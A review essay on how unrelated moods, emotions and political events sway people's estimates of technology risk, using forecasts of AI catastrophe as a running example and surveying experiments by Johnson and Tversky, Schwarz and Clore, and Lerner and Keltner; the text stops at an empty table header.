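# How unrelated mood and political events affect judgments of technology risk

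## What counts as contamination, and what counts as learning from bad news

Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask people to put numbers on dangers, including ones that have never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Psychologists have found that these numbers can depend on how a person feels, even when the feeling has nothing to do with the danger. Suppose a polling firm calls a woman on Monday and asks for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100, and she answers 24 percent. On Tuesday something bad happens. On Wednesday the firm asks her again, and she answers 30 percent.

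She may have let a bad day affect her judgment, or she may have learned something. We can't tell which from her two numbers, because that depends on what happened on Tuesday and how it influenced her answer.

### Feelings and answers

Psychologists use "affect" for any feeling of goodness or badness, from a vague mood to a sharp fright. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, classify affect by its source. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging, such as dread at the thought of a nuclear accident. Incidental affect is a mood or emotion with an unrelated cause. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, give the example of an investor deciding whether to buy a stock. Her fear at the thought of the price falling is integral. Any feeling caused by the television program playing while she phones her broker is incidental,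 and so irrelevant to the decision by definition.

One event can produce both integral and incidental feelings. Suppose Tuesday's bad news was an election that the woman's side lost. Her alarm that the winner will let AI companies do as they like is integral to a judgment about AI risk, while her gloom about what the winner will do to her taxes is incidental to it. She may well be unable to tell the two apart, and a researcher cannot do so by asking only whether she feels good or bad.

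Researchers also collect different kinds of answer. Some ask for a frequency, such as the number of people who die in floods each year, some ask for a probability, as the polling firm did, and others ask people to rate their worry on a scale, say from 0 to 5. A rise in one need not bring a rise in the others, and Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) explain why in *Risk as Feelings*. Feelings about a risk depend heavily on how vividly a person can picture the outcome and on what that person has lived through. They barely respond to changes in probability, though deliberate assessments do. Someone can therefore be terrified of flying while knowing that crashes are rare, yet feel little when getting into a car. So a jump in worry about AI after bad news does not show that anyone now thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

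Because flood deaths are recorded, researchers can check whether a gloomy person's estimate of their frequency is further from the truth than a cheerful person's. They can't check estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is no comparable record.

The way researchers ask for a probability or a rating, called elicitation, can change the answer even when nothing has happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a clear example from a study run for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. The study brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, meaning people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe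 (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1 percent. The researchers also asked how likely it was that evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. When the concerned group made a quick forecast in about ten minutes, their median was 40 percent. When they were asked again in very slightly different words, with about an hour to think, their median was 25 percent. That gap is larger than the one between Monday and Wednesday, so the polling firm should ask in exactly the same way both times.

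### The test of relevance

Write T for the catastrophe and E for Tuesday's event. E is irrelevant to T when P(T|E) = P(T), which is to say that the chance of the catastrophe, given that the event has happened, is the same as it was without that knowledge. There is an equivalent way to put this that is often easier to apply. Ask how likely the event would be in a world that is heading for the catastrophe, and how likely in a world that is not. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and E is irrelevant when the ratio is 1. Bayes' theorem connects the two versions:

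P(T|E) / P(not T|E) = [P(E|T) / P(E|not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)]

The odds of a risk after an event are the odds before it multiplied by the event's likelihood ratio. An event that gives no evidence about the risk has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged. Contamination is any change in a risk estimate caused by such an event.

One reason to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), is that logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. An event then shifts a person's log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, whatever probability they started from. The scale also makes changes in small probabilities comparable with changes in large ones. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. The second move is thirty times as large in percentage points, but the first is larger in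 log-odds, at 0.69 against 0.22.

Now suppose Tuesday's event was an earthquake that killed thousands of people in a distant country. Earthquakes have nothing to do with machine learning, so this one was just as likely in a world on its way to an AI catastrophe as in any other, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the earthquake moved the woman's estimate from 24 to 30 percent, the rise of about 0.3 in her log-odds is contamination, because the earthquake gave her no evidence about AI risk.

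An earthquake itself is irrelevant to AI, but news coverage of it can include relevant information. An earthquake that flattened Taiwan's chip factories would slow the development of AI, so someone could reasonably revise her estimate of AI risk after hearing about it. So could someone who watched a government botch the rescue and concluded that governments would botch an AI emergency too.

An election is harder. Suppose the winner has promised to drop the planned rules for AI companies. The concerned group in the 2023 study had a median estimate of catastrophe of 18 percent if the AI regulation in one of the study's questions came about, and 27.77 percent if it did not. (The team asked for the first figure and calculated the second.) They put the chance of the regulation itself at 36 percent. No single participant need have held all three medians, but imagine a woman who does. Her overall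 estimate should be

0.36 × 18 + 0.64 × 27.77 ≈ 24 percent,

which is what she told the interviewer on Monday. If the result persuades her that the chance of regulation has dropped to 10 percent, her estimate should become

0.10 × 18 + 0.90 × 27.77 ≈ 27 percent.

So if she is consistent, she must raise her estimate by about two and a half points, which is a rise of 0.13 in log-odds, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. If she had answered 27 percent on Wednesday, there would be nothing to explain. She answered 30, a rise more than double what her beliefs about regulation support. Even this does not prove bias, since the election may have changed her mind about other things that bear on AI, such as the prospects for cooperation with other countries. A shift after a relevant event is not in itself a bias, but researchers can ask whether it is too big.

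It is not always obvious which way a judgment should reasonably shift, either. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a new AI law might lower the risk and yet be a bad sign, because legislators may have passed it only after AI had become alarming. A forecaster who approves of the law could therefore reasonably become more worried on learning that it passed.

Researchers also can't sort events into relevant and irrelevant by their subject. Members of the concerned group gave a median estimate of 40 percent for an AI catastrophe if at least two major powers were in a declared war with each other for a year or more, and about 19 percent if not, although the description of the war did not mention AI. Their median was 21 percent whether or not the US passed a law requiring tests of AI systems before release. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts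 and superforecasters about which events would substantially change their estimates of AI-caused extinction. About a quarter of the resulting questions were social, political or economic.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the same before-and-after notation to score questions that language models propose about future events. One of their examples is also an election. Whether the Democrats win the House of Representatives may be evidence about the chance of a recession, because the party in control affects the economy. They prefer to measure the value of information, which weights each possible change of belief by its probability, because likelihood ratios ignore the chance that the event happens. That matters when choosing questions in advance, but by Wednesday the event has happened, so the likelihood ratio is the relevant measure.

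People can assign different likelihood ratios to the same event. The median skeptic in the 2023 study would not have changed a 0.1 percent estimate if leading alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) halved their own estimates, while the median concerned participant would have gone down to 6 percent. Neither is being inconsistent. Judging the woman's Wednesday answer fairly therefore requires her own view of how the event bears on the risk, ideally from before it happened. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site, collects such views. Forecasters estimate the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then estimate it again supposing that some nearer event does or does not occur.

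### How an event reaches an answer

Tuesday's event can affect Wednesday's number by three routes, one of which is feeling. The event leaves the woman low, and when the interviewer asks about AI, she mistakes her low mood for a reaction to AI. Västfjäll and colleagues write that people judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and have trouble telling that feeling from one they already had. If something reminds them that their mood came from elsewhere, such as the rain outside, they tend to discount it, and sometimes they overcorrect and judge against their mood. The same review argues that an unrelated mood has the most influence when the thing being judged stirs only weak or unclear feelings. In a charity experiment it cites, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the recipient was an anonymous statistic, but not when the recipient was a named child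 in a photograph. If that carries over to AI, which is a very different subject, the people most affected would be those who have never given AI catastrophe much thought, and they make up a large share of most public surveys.

Risk estimates can also shift in response to new information, and such a shift can be perfectly sound. The 2023 study ran just after the release of the language model GPT-4, while governments were beginning to respond. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them gave policy responses as the reason, and one of these three had gone from 60 to 30 percent. The researchers had collected written explanations. Without them, a reader could just as easily have attributed the drop to improved mood.

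The last route is expressive responding, which means answering a survey to show loyalty or displeasure instead of to report a belief. The woman's estimate is still 24 percent, but she says 30 because she is furious about the election and uses the question to express her anger. This contaminates the survey result without changing her belief.

A lost election can affect a person's judgment of a risk by all three routes in one evening, and the interviewer sees only the combined effect. Experimenters therefore like to use events that plainly carry no information about the risk, as Johnson and Tversky did in 1983 when they gave people newspaper stories to read and then asked about causes of death.

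Researchers disagree about how bad news affects risk estimates apart from the information it provides. The oldest view is that a bad feeling raises estimates of every risk, whatever caused the feeling. Others think the effect depends on the emotion, with fear raising estimates and anger lowering them. A third view is that worries compete, so new alarm about one danger reduces concern about the rest. Some researchers accept some of the laboratory results but think the effect is small or absent in ordinary life. Others doubt that passing moods matter much. They think people's estimates of different risks move together because of a lasting outlook, or because people soundly infer that whatever makes one disaster likelier makes others likelier too. In the forecasting tournament that preceded the 2023 study, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every extinction risk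 they considered, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the gap was by far the widest for AI. A temporary bad mood shared by all the experts would be an odd explanation for this pattern.

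## The case that a bad mood raises every risk estimate

The view that a bad feeling raises estimates of every risk, whatever caused the feeling, rests largely on four experiments that the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983 as *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*. They had briefly described the first three in 1981, in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*.

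### Sad stories and causes of death

Tversky and Johnson started from a study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People thought homicide was much more common than suicide, when the reverse is true. Lichtenstein's group attributed this to memory, since homicides make the news and so come to mind easily. Tversky and Johnson thought memory was only part of the explanation. Reading about a disaster gives people a little information but also upsets them, and Tversky and Johnson wanted to know what effect being upset has by itself.

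They told participants that the study was about newspaper reporting and gave them a graphic account, written like a news story, of one person's death. Readers then reported feeling much more depressed than a control group who had not read such a story. Later, in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the stories, everyone estimated how many people die of various causes. For someone who had read about a leukemia victim, the list included similar causes, such as stomach and lung cancer, and unrelated ones, such as tornadoes and airplane accidents.

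The story gave readers no reason to change any of these estimates. Leukemia kills many people every year, so one death from it is close to certain whether the yearly toll is somewhat higher or lower than a reader had supposed. Any change in the estimates must therefore come from something other than evidence.

Tversky and Johnson described four possible outcomes. The story might have no effect, which is what the evidence in it justifies. It might raise only the estimate for the cause of death in the story, which they called local generalization. It might also raise estimates for similar causes, with larger increases for closer similarity, so that a leukemia story would affect estimates for lung cancer a good deal and airplane accidents hardly at all. They called this gradient generalization. Or it might raise every estimate on the list, which they called global generalization.

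In Experiment 1, with 72 participants, those who read sad stories gave risk estimates 74 percent higher overall than the control group's, and the increase did not depend on whether the story matched the risk. People who had read about leukemia raised their estimates for unrelated accidents as much as for cancer.

A result like this could mean that the experiment was too crude to detect an effect of similarity, so Johnson and Tversky designed Experiment 2 to give local and gradient effects a better chance of appearing. Only the global rise appeared. The size of that rise is less certain than its breadth. Tversky and Johnson estimated it at about 40 percent in their 1981 account of the first two studies, well below the 74 percent in the later paper's first experiment, and I would not rely on either figure.

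Experiment 3 gives the strongest evidence of the four. Johnson and Tversky added questions about misfortunes that don't kill anyone, such as divorce and bankruptcy, and a story without death or danger in which one bad thing after another happens to a character. The story made readers sad without mentioning any of the hazards on the list. Their estimates rose in almost the same pattern as those of people who had read about a death. The story probably taught them nothing relevant to the risk of tornadoes, so their mood is the most likely explanation.

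In Experiment 4, participants read a happy story, and risk estimates fell across the board by about as much as they had risen earlier. This rules out the explanation that reading any vivid story raises people's estimates.

People might have shown no gradient simply because they don't think of some causes of death as more alike than others. Johnson and Tversky checked this with a separate task, in which they told people that one risk had been underestimated and let them revise their other estimates. People revised similar risks the most, so they do use similarity when they get new information, even though they ignored it when their mood changed. Researchers can use this difference to tell the effects of information and mood apart. If a report of a chemical leak raises people's estimates a lot for chemical plants, somewhat for oil refineries and not at all for skin cancer, they have probably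 drawn a conclusion from it. A similar rise in all three would probably come from a worse mood.

Johnson and Tversky also asked readers whether the story had affected their estimates, and few thought it had. A polling firm therefore could not find out whether a bad day had influenced the woman's 30 percent estimate by asking her.

For rare events, a rise in frequency is nearly the same as a rise in odds. If a sad story multiplied her odds of an AI catastrophe by as much as it multiplied estimates of deaths, a 40 percent rise in the odds would move her from 24 percent to about 31 percent, and a 74 percent rise would move her to about 35 percent. The smaller rise would roughly match her jump between Monday and Wednesday. The larger rise would move the median skeptic from 0.1 percent to 0.17 percent.

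Extending these results to AI is a large extrapolation. The list of risks in the 1983 experiments did include some technological hazards, and the closest to AI were ones like toxic chemicals and nuclear accidents. But participants were estimating how many people die, a number that exists and that they might half remember, not the probability of something that has never happened. Whether a mood would influence that kind of probability more or less than a death toll depends on how moods affect answers, and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms.

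### Mistaking a mood for a reaction

A bad mood could raise a risk estimate if a person mistook it for a reaction to the technology, as the woman would if she took her low mood on Wednesday for a reaction to AI. Schwarz (2010) builds a general account on this mistake in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*. Emotions are somewhat protected against it because they start suddenly and have an obvious object, such as the thing a person is angry about. Moods lack this protection because they come on gradually, they last, and nothing in the feeling itself points to a cause.

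This explains the global result for the newspaper stories quite well. A reader in a low mood feels bad when she considers stomach cancer, and she also feels bad when she considers tornadoes. The same mood affects how she feels about each risk, whatever the story was about.

Unlike its rivals, the theory predicts that a mood should lose its influence once people believe something else is causing it. Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in 1983. They put participants in a happy or sad mood by asking them to describe a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. The experiment took place in an odd little room, so they could plausibly tell some participants that the room tended to make people feel elated and others that it tended to make people feel depressed. They then asked participants how satisfied they were with their lives.

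Sad participants who thought the room was depressing them gave the same ratings as people whose mood had not been manipulated, because they attributed their sadness to the room. Sad participants who thought the room should be cheering them up gave their sadness more weight, since they felt it in spite of the room. Beliefs about the room had no such effect on happy participants. In a telephone survey conducted on sunny and rainy days, the effect of bad weather similarly disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather.

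Both studies asked people to judge their own lives. A participant who decided to ignore her sadness still knew a lot about her life and could answer from that. Schwarz argues that people overcorrect when they lack such knowledge and have to guess how much to adjust for the feeling. If he is right, reminding people of the source of their mood should work well for questions they know something about, but could backfire on a question like the chance of an AI catastrophe, where most respondents have little else to go on.

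According to the theory, a bad mood need not raise every estimate, because the implications of a feeling depend on the question. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that people who felt happy while reading a sad story could conclude that it was a poor sad story. By the same reasoning, the woman's low mood should raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and lower her estimate of the chance that AI will cure diseases. Together, the two answers would look like a considered opinion about AI.

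The other complication came from trying to explain why suggestions about the room affected sad participants but not happy ones. Schwarz and Clore first supposed that sadness, being less usual than mild contentment, makes people look for a cause and so leaves them open to such suggestions. This implied that an unexplained sad mood should distract people from other tasks. Schwarz and other colleagues tested this by asking people to assess strong and weak arguments. They found instead that sad participants thought the arguments through and happy ones did not. Schwarz now holds that a bad mood signals that something in the situation is wrong, which prompts people to attend to details, while a good mood signals that all is well and lets them rely on general impressions. A low mood may therefore make a forecaster both gloomier and more careful. If unease leads her to look up the figures, she could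 end up with a better estimate than a cheerful colleague.

### Remembering bad things

The older account, which Gordon Bower and Alice Isen's group developed around 1980, attributes the effect to memory. A sad mood makes sad memories easier to recall. If people judge how common something is by how easily cases come to mind, as Lichtenstein's participants seemed to, then a sad person will think of more cases of nearly any misfortune and raise all her risk estimates.

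On this account, it should not matter what people think caused their mood, because the sad memories come to mind either way. Schwarz and Clore designed their experiment to favor this account. Participants had just recalled a sad event, so both their mood and the task should have made other sad memories easier to recall. Yet those who blamed the room for their mood showed no sign of this in their ratings.

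Another problem is that mood affects recall asymmetrically, according to research summarized in *People's Financial Choice Depends on their Previous Task Success or Failure*. People in a good mood recall more good memories and fewer bad ones, while people in a bad mood recall fewer good memories but no more bad ones. An estimate of deaths from fire depends on how many fires come to mind, and hardly at all on happy memories. If the asymmetry holds, a happy story should have lowered estimates in the 1983 experiments and a sad story should have left them about the same, but Johnson and Tversky found changes of comparable size in both directions.

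I don't think this rules out the memory account for the experiments on estimating deaths, though. Schwarz and Clore asked people to rate their own lives, which people can do by consulting how they feel. Someone asked how many people die of stomach cancer has to give a number, and recalling cases is a natural way to find one.

### One feeling for both risk and benefit

A third account concerns feelings about the hazard itself. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, started from the finding that the more risky people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. People see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. This is odd because, among technologies in use, higher risk should, if anything, go with higher benefit, since people tend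 to ban activities that are dangerous and useless.

Finucane and colleagues proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their good and bad associations with it. A person with warm feelings about cellular phones would call them useful and safe. This shortcut is called the affect heuristic, and people should rely on it more when they have no time to think. To test this, the researchers had 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, calculated for each item, averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For chemical plants it was −0.62 against −0.10, and for nuclear power plants −0.30 against −0.07.

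The samples were small, and the comparison looks weaker when one calculates the correlation within each student's own ratings (−0.45 against −0.33). A negative correlation also doesn't prove that feelings affect the ratings. People asked "how risky is it?" may answer with the net balance of harm and good, which would produce the same negative correlation without any influence from feelings.

In a second experiment, the team told people about only the risks of a technology, or only its benefits, and looked at whether their rating of the other changed. Someone who reads that nuclear power is more dangerous than she thought should like it less and so see less benefit in it, even though she has read nothing about benefits. The results broadly matched this prediction.

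Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British, after publicly registering their plans and predictions. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a passage about each, and rated them again. They lowered their benefit ratings by an average of 1.01 points after reading that the risks were high, and raised them by 0.74 after reading that the risks were low. They lowered their risk ratings by 0.62 after reading that the benefits were high. People who read that the benefits were small believed it, but their risk ratings fell slightly, by 0.14, although the theory predicts a rise.

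Across the three technologies and four kinds of passage, the shifts in risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original study. The effect on technology ratings is therefore real and large. Efendic and colleagues add that neither they nor the original team showed that feeling produces it. Perhaps people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good" and adjust one rating to suit the other.

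This bears on mood only if an unrelated mood can get mixed up with the feelings a technology arouses. If it can, a bad day should raise the woman's estimate of the danger from AI and also make AI seem less useful to her. Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire could not show this, because causes of death have no benefits to rate.

Efendic and colleagues partly tested this by asking American participants to rate how pleasant and how energized they felt, on scales from −100 to 100. The link between risk and benefit was somewhat stronger in people who felt more pleasant. Västfjäll and other colleagues had found the reverse in 2014 when they put people in a bad mood, which strengthened the link and raised perceived risk. The Efendic result fits Schwarz's idea that contented people rely on general impressions, and Efendic and colleagues suggest something similar.

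The finding is weak evidence either way. The interaction was small, and the team measured moods without changing them. Few participants felt bad, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a bad mood. The analysis also tested how strongly the two ratings moved together, so it would not have shown whether participants in a bad mood rated all three technologies as riskier from the start.

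### Which comes first, the cases or the feeling?

Someone may overestimate a danger that frightens her because she remembers many cases of it (the memory account) or simply because she feels dread (the affect heuristic). In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) tried to separate the two explanations by changing each factor independently.

The 143 American participants considered eleven causes of death, from Alzheimer's disease to fire. For each one, they were asked to list either two or eight family members, friends or acquaintances who had died of it. They were also randomly shown either an upsetting picture, such as a photograph of a cancerous stomach lining, or no picture. They then estimated how many Americans the cause kills each year and said how much public money should go toward saving one person from it.

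People asked to recall eight cases gave higher answers than people asked to recall two. The median estimate of deaths was 30,000 against 25,000, and the median sum of money was 50,000 against 40,000. The pictures made no detectable difference to either answer. Efendić tentatively suggests that recalling more cases makes people feel worse, which in turn leads them to give higher estimates. The statistical support for this sequence is thin, with a confidence interval for the indirect effect running from 0.001 to 0.017.

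The comparison between recall and feeling was also rather uneven. The pictures lowered people's ratings of how they felt by only about one point on a hundred-point scale, from 18.5 to 17.4. Causes of death are already unpleasant, so there was little room to make them more so. In over 60 percent of judgments, participants could not name anyone who had died of the cause in question, and in those judgments neither the request for more cases nor the picture had any significant effect.

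All the feelings in this experiment were integral, so it does not test the effect of mood. It does show that recalled cases affect the kind of estimate Johnson and Tversky collected. A sad mood might therefore have raised their participants' estimates through memory after all.

The two accounts predict different effects of mood on estimates of AI catastrophe. If moods work through memory, a sad mood should affect these estimates less than estimates of deaths from fire, because nobody has lost a relative to an AI catastrophe and there is little to recall beyond films and some alarming news. If people instead mistake their mood for a reaction to the question, the effect should be larger for AI catastrophe, since they have so little else to base an answer on. As far as I can tell, nobody has run the experiment that would decide between the two accounts.

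### What later studies add

There is more evidence on risks in general. Waters (2008), in *Feeling good, feeling bad, and feeling at-risk*, reviewed 23 years of research on how unrelated moods affect people's estimates of the likelihood of health hazards and life events. People in good moods consistently gave more optimistic estimates than people in bad moods, except that anger had the same effect as a good mood. Johnson and Tversky's result was evidently not a fluke. But the review covers illnesses and life events, not technologies, and because it relies on published studies, any bias toward publishing positive results would also affect its findings.

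Individual experiments since then have had mixed results. *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception*, which recorded participants' brain responses as well as their judgments, reports that people with a negative incidental emotion overestimated risk, while people with a positive one judged it more precisely. The first finding agrees with Johnson and Tversky. The second is hard to reconcile with their happy readers, whose risk estimates fell for no good reason, or with the idea that sad people are more careful.

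In the first study in *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain*, participants watched films meant to make them feel good or bad. The films changed the feelings they reported, but not how risky they judged the situation to be or how much attention they paid to signs of danger. The films seem to have been about skiing. If so, the feelings were partly about the thing being judged and should have influenced the judgment more easily than an unrelated mood would.

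Feeling dominant, which roughly means in control, can also change probability estimates without making people pessimistic. In the second study of *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, participants did a writing task about their own lives that made them feel more or less dominant, then estimated the probability of neutral events. Those who felt more dominant tended to avoid extreme answers, giving likelier and less likely events more similar probabilities. This raises small estimates and lowers large ones, so a researcher who asked only about rare disasters would see higher estimates and could easily mistake them for pessimism.

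Participants in mood experiments may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. In *Does mood really influence comparative optimism?*, Drace, Desrichard and colleagues (2009) report six experiments on comparative optimism, the belief that one is less likely than other people to suffer misfortunes. In the first four, they used a method chosen to reveal as little as possible about its purpose, and it changed people's moods but not their comparative optimism. The fifth compared this method with the common one of having people write about a happy or sad event in their lives. Both changed mood equally well, but only the writing task affected optimism. The sixth gave some preliminary evidence that participants were responding to what they thought the experimenter expected.

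Schwarz and Clore also used this kind of writing task to put people in a mood. Their results are harder to explain as compliance, though, because a participant trying to please them would have had to work out that a sad person in a supposedly depressing room ought to report an ordinary level of satisfaction. Johnson and Tversky used stories instead of the writing task, and presented the stories and the risk questionnaire as separate matters. Their participants mostly denied that the stories had influenced them. Comparative optimism also differs from an estimate of how many people die in fires, since a sad person could raise her risk estimates for herself and for everyone else by the same amount, leaving her comparative optimism unchanged.

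A large repeat of the original experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, would help most. Nobody appears to have published a preregistered direct replication of Johnson and Tversky in the four decades since their paper came out. The closest study is *Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments* (2025), a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers had results. It used 780 American participants to repeat three experiments on fear and anger by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner. The results supported Lerner and Keltner's theory, but not for judgments of negative events, the kind Johnson and Tversky had asked about.

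## The case that fear and anger push risk estimates in opposite directions

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in 2000 that fear and anger push risk estimates in opposite directions, because the two emotions come with different beliefs about the situation. If any bad mood raised every risk estimate, as Johnson and Tversky's sad stories did, both emotions would make people more pessimistic.

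### Certainty and control

Lerner and Keltner built on work by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, who described each emotion by the judgments, or appraisals, that go with it. These appraisals cover how pleasant a situation is, how much effort and attention it demands, how certain it is, who is responsible for it, and who or what controls it.

Fear and anger are both responses to bad situations, but fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger comes with certainty and a sense of control. A woman who hears a noise downstairs at night doesn't know what it is or whether she could deal with it. If a driver hits her parked car and swears at her, she knows what happened and whose fault it was, and she can think of several things to do about it.

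According to the theory, the appraisal-tendency framework, these judgments outlast the event that caused them. Until the original problem goes away, the frightened woman tends to see other things as uncertain and out of her hands, while the angry woman tends to see them as settled and manageable. People generally see less risk when they feel certain and in control, so fear should raise risk estimates and anger should lower them. Happy people also feel certain and in control, so an angry person's estimates should be closer to a happy person's than to a frightened person's. This would explain why anger affected estimates much as a good mood did in Waters's review of health risks.

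If this is right, fear could explain why the woman in the polling example raised her estimate from 24 to 30 percent after the election. Anger should have lowered her estimate, so if the election made her furious, the rise would need another explanation, such as expressive responding.

Emotions could also differ simply in which events they make seem likelier. In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) ran four studies to test whether people in a bad mood expect bad events in general or only events that match their particular emotion. Expectations matched the emotion, with sad people judging saddening events likelier and angry people judging infuriating events likelier.

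On Lerner and Keltner's account, anger should lower a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, while on DeSteno's the effect depends on whether the person finds the catastrophe infuriating. Many people would be furious if a disaster happened because a company ignored warnings, but frightened or sad if it happened despite everyone's best efforts. Angry respondents might therefore give a higher estimate when a survey question names a culprit.

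### The first tests

Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk*. In Study 1, 75 students imagined a disease threatening 600 people and chose between a program that would certainly save some and one that might save everyone or no one. Fearful students preferred the certain program, while angry students preferred the gamble. In Study 2, 601 people compared their own chances of 26 life events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy, with those of similar people. Fearful people were pessimistic about their chances, while angry and happy people were optimistic.

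Both studies measured how fearful or angry people generally are, so they could not show that the emotion caused the difference. Study 4 made some participants afraid and others angry, and their risk estimates differed in the same way. Participants' sense of control accounted for part of the effect, as the theory requires.

Lerner and Keltner reasoned that emotions can influence a judgment most when an event is ambiguous, meaning neither clearly predictable and controllable nor clearly the opposite. In their Study 3, which had 118 participants, anger was associated with optimism about ambiguous events, but fearful and angry people differed much less about unambiguous ones. The theory therefore gives no clear reason to expect anger to lower people's estimates of a danger they consider plainly unpredictable and beyond their control, which is probably how many people see an AI catastrophe.

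Some of this evidence was fragile. Sirui Lu, Emir Efendić and Gilad Feldman repeated the first three studies in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments*. They point out that some p-values in Studies 1 and 3 were 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Lerner and Keltner missed that threshold even with one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result significant. In Study 3, they also compared only people who scored unusually high on one emotion and not on the others, which discarded information about everyone else.

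### A national experiment after 11 September

The best-known test took place two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A survey company sent a questionnaire to a random sample of its national panel, and 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 gave usable answers (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*).

The researchers randomly assigned each person to feel angry, afraid or sad. People in the anger group wrote about what made them angriest about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording of people in an Arab country celebrating. The fear group wrote about what frightened them and got a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism. The sadness group wrote about what saddened them and learned about a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent,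 of eight events in the next twelve months, for themselves and for the average American.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports that fear increased risk estimates and plans for precautions, while anger reduced both. This was true of emotions the researchers induced and of emotions people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap. A year later, the researchers induced fear and anger again in some of the same people and got the same result.

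Few experiments on emotion have had a sample this good, and random assignment means that the groups differed only by chance at the start. It is less clear what the result means for contamination. The fear group had just received a warning about anthrax, and one of the eight events was taking antibiotics for anthrax. Their fear was integral to that question, and the warning may also have given them information. Three of the other terror-related events were having trouble sleeping because of terrorism, traveling less than usual and screening mail for suspicious items. A frightened person who predicts that she will sleep badly may be right, rather than overestimating a danger. The three routine risks, catching the flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism and dying from any cause, come much closer to a test of contamination.

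The experiment also had no group in a neutral mood, so a gap between frightened and angry participants could arise because fear raised estimates, because anger lowered them, or both. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, cite a 2006 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that supports the explanation that fear raised them. People who felt more fear about scenarios of terrorism and natural disaster gave higher estimates of the risk of death, while their anger made no difference once the researchers took fear into account.

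Mandel and Vartanian then ran an experiment with a neutral group and with emotions unrelated to terrorism. They told 120 University of Toronto students that they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, students watched a clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* to make them afraid, a clip from *My Bodyguard* to make them angry, or, for the neutral group, abstract shapes in motion. In the second, they rated the threat that either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden posed to security and to people's rights, on a scale from 1 to 7.

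The clips produced the intended emotions, but neither clip changed the threat ratings. On a scale from 0 to 8, the fear group rated their fear at 4.6, against 0.8 in the neutral group, and the anger group rated their anger at 5.4, against 1.1. The experiment had only about 40 people per emotion, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect, and asking people to rate their feelings before the main questions may have weakened any effect. Still, the emotions were strong and had an unrelated cause, as contamination requires.

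People who felt worse overall after the clips saw more threat (a correlation of 0.24), apparently because they also felt worse about Bush or bin Laden. This correlation does not show that any bad feeling raises risk estimates. If it did, both upsetting clips should have raised the ratings above those of the neutral group, and they did not. A July 2009 abstract of the same experiment reports the link only among students who rated Bush, so it seems to depend on how one analyzes the data.

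### The replication

Lu and colleagues' replication is much larger, with 780 participants recruited online in 2022. It was published online in December 2025 in the same journal as the 2001 studies. Participants filled in scales measuring how angry, fearful and happy they generally are. They then compared their own chances of 23 life events with those of other online workers of their age and gender, from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely). Eleven events were good, such as getting a new job offer, and twelve were bad, such as developing cancer.

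Lu and colleagues scored the answers so that a higher number always meant more optimism. For a bad event, optimism meant thinking it less likely to happen to oneself than to others. The table shows how much optimism differs with a one-point difference on each emotion scale, holding the other two emotions constant.

| Events | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
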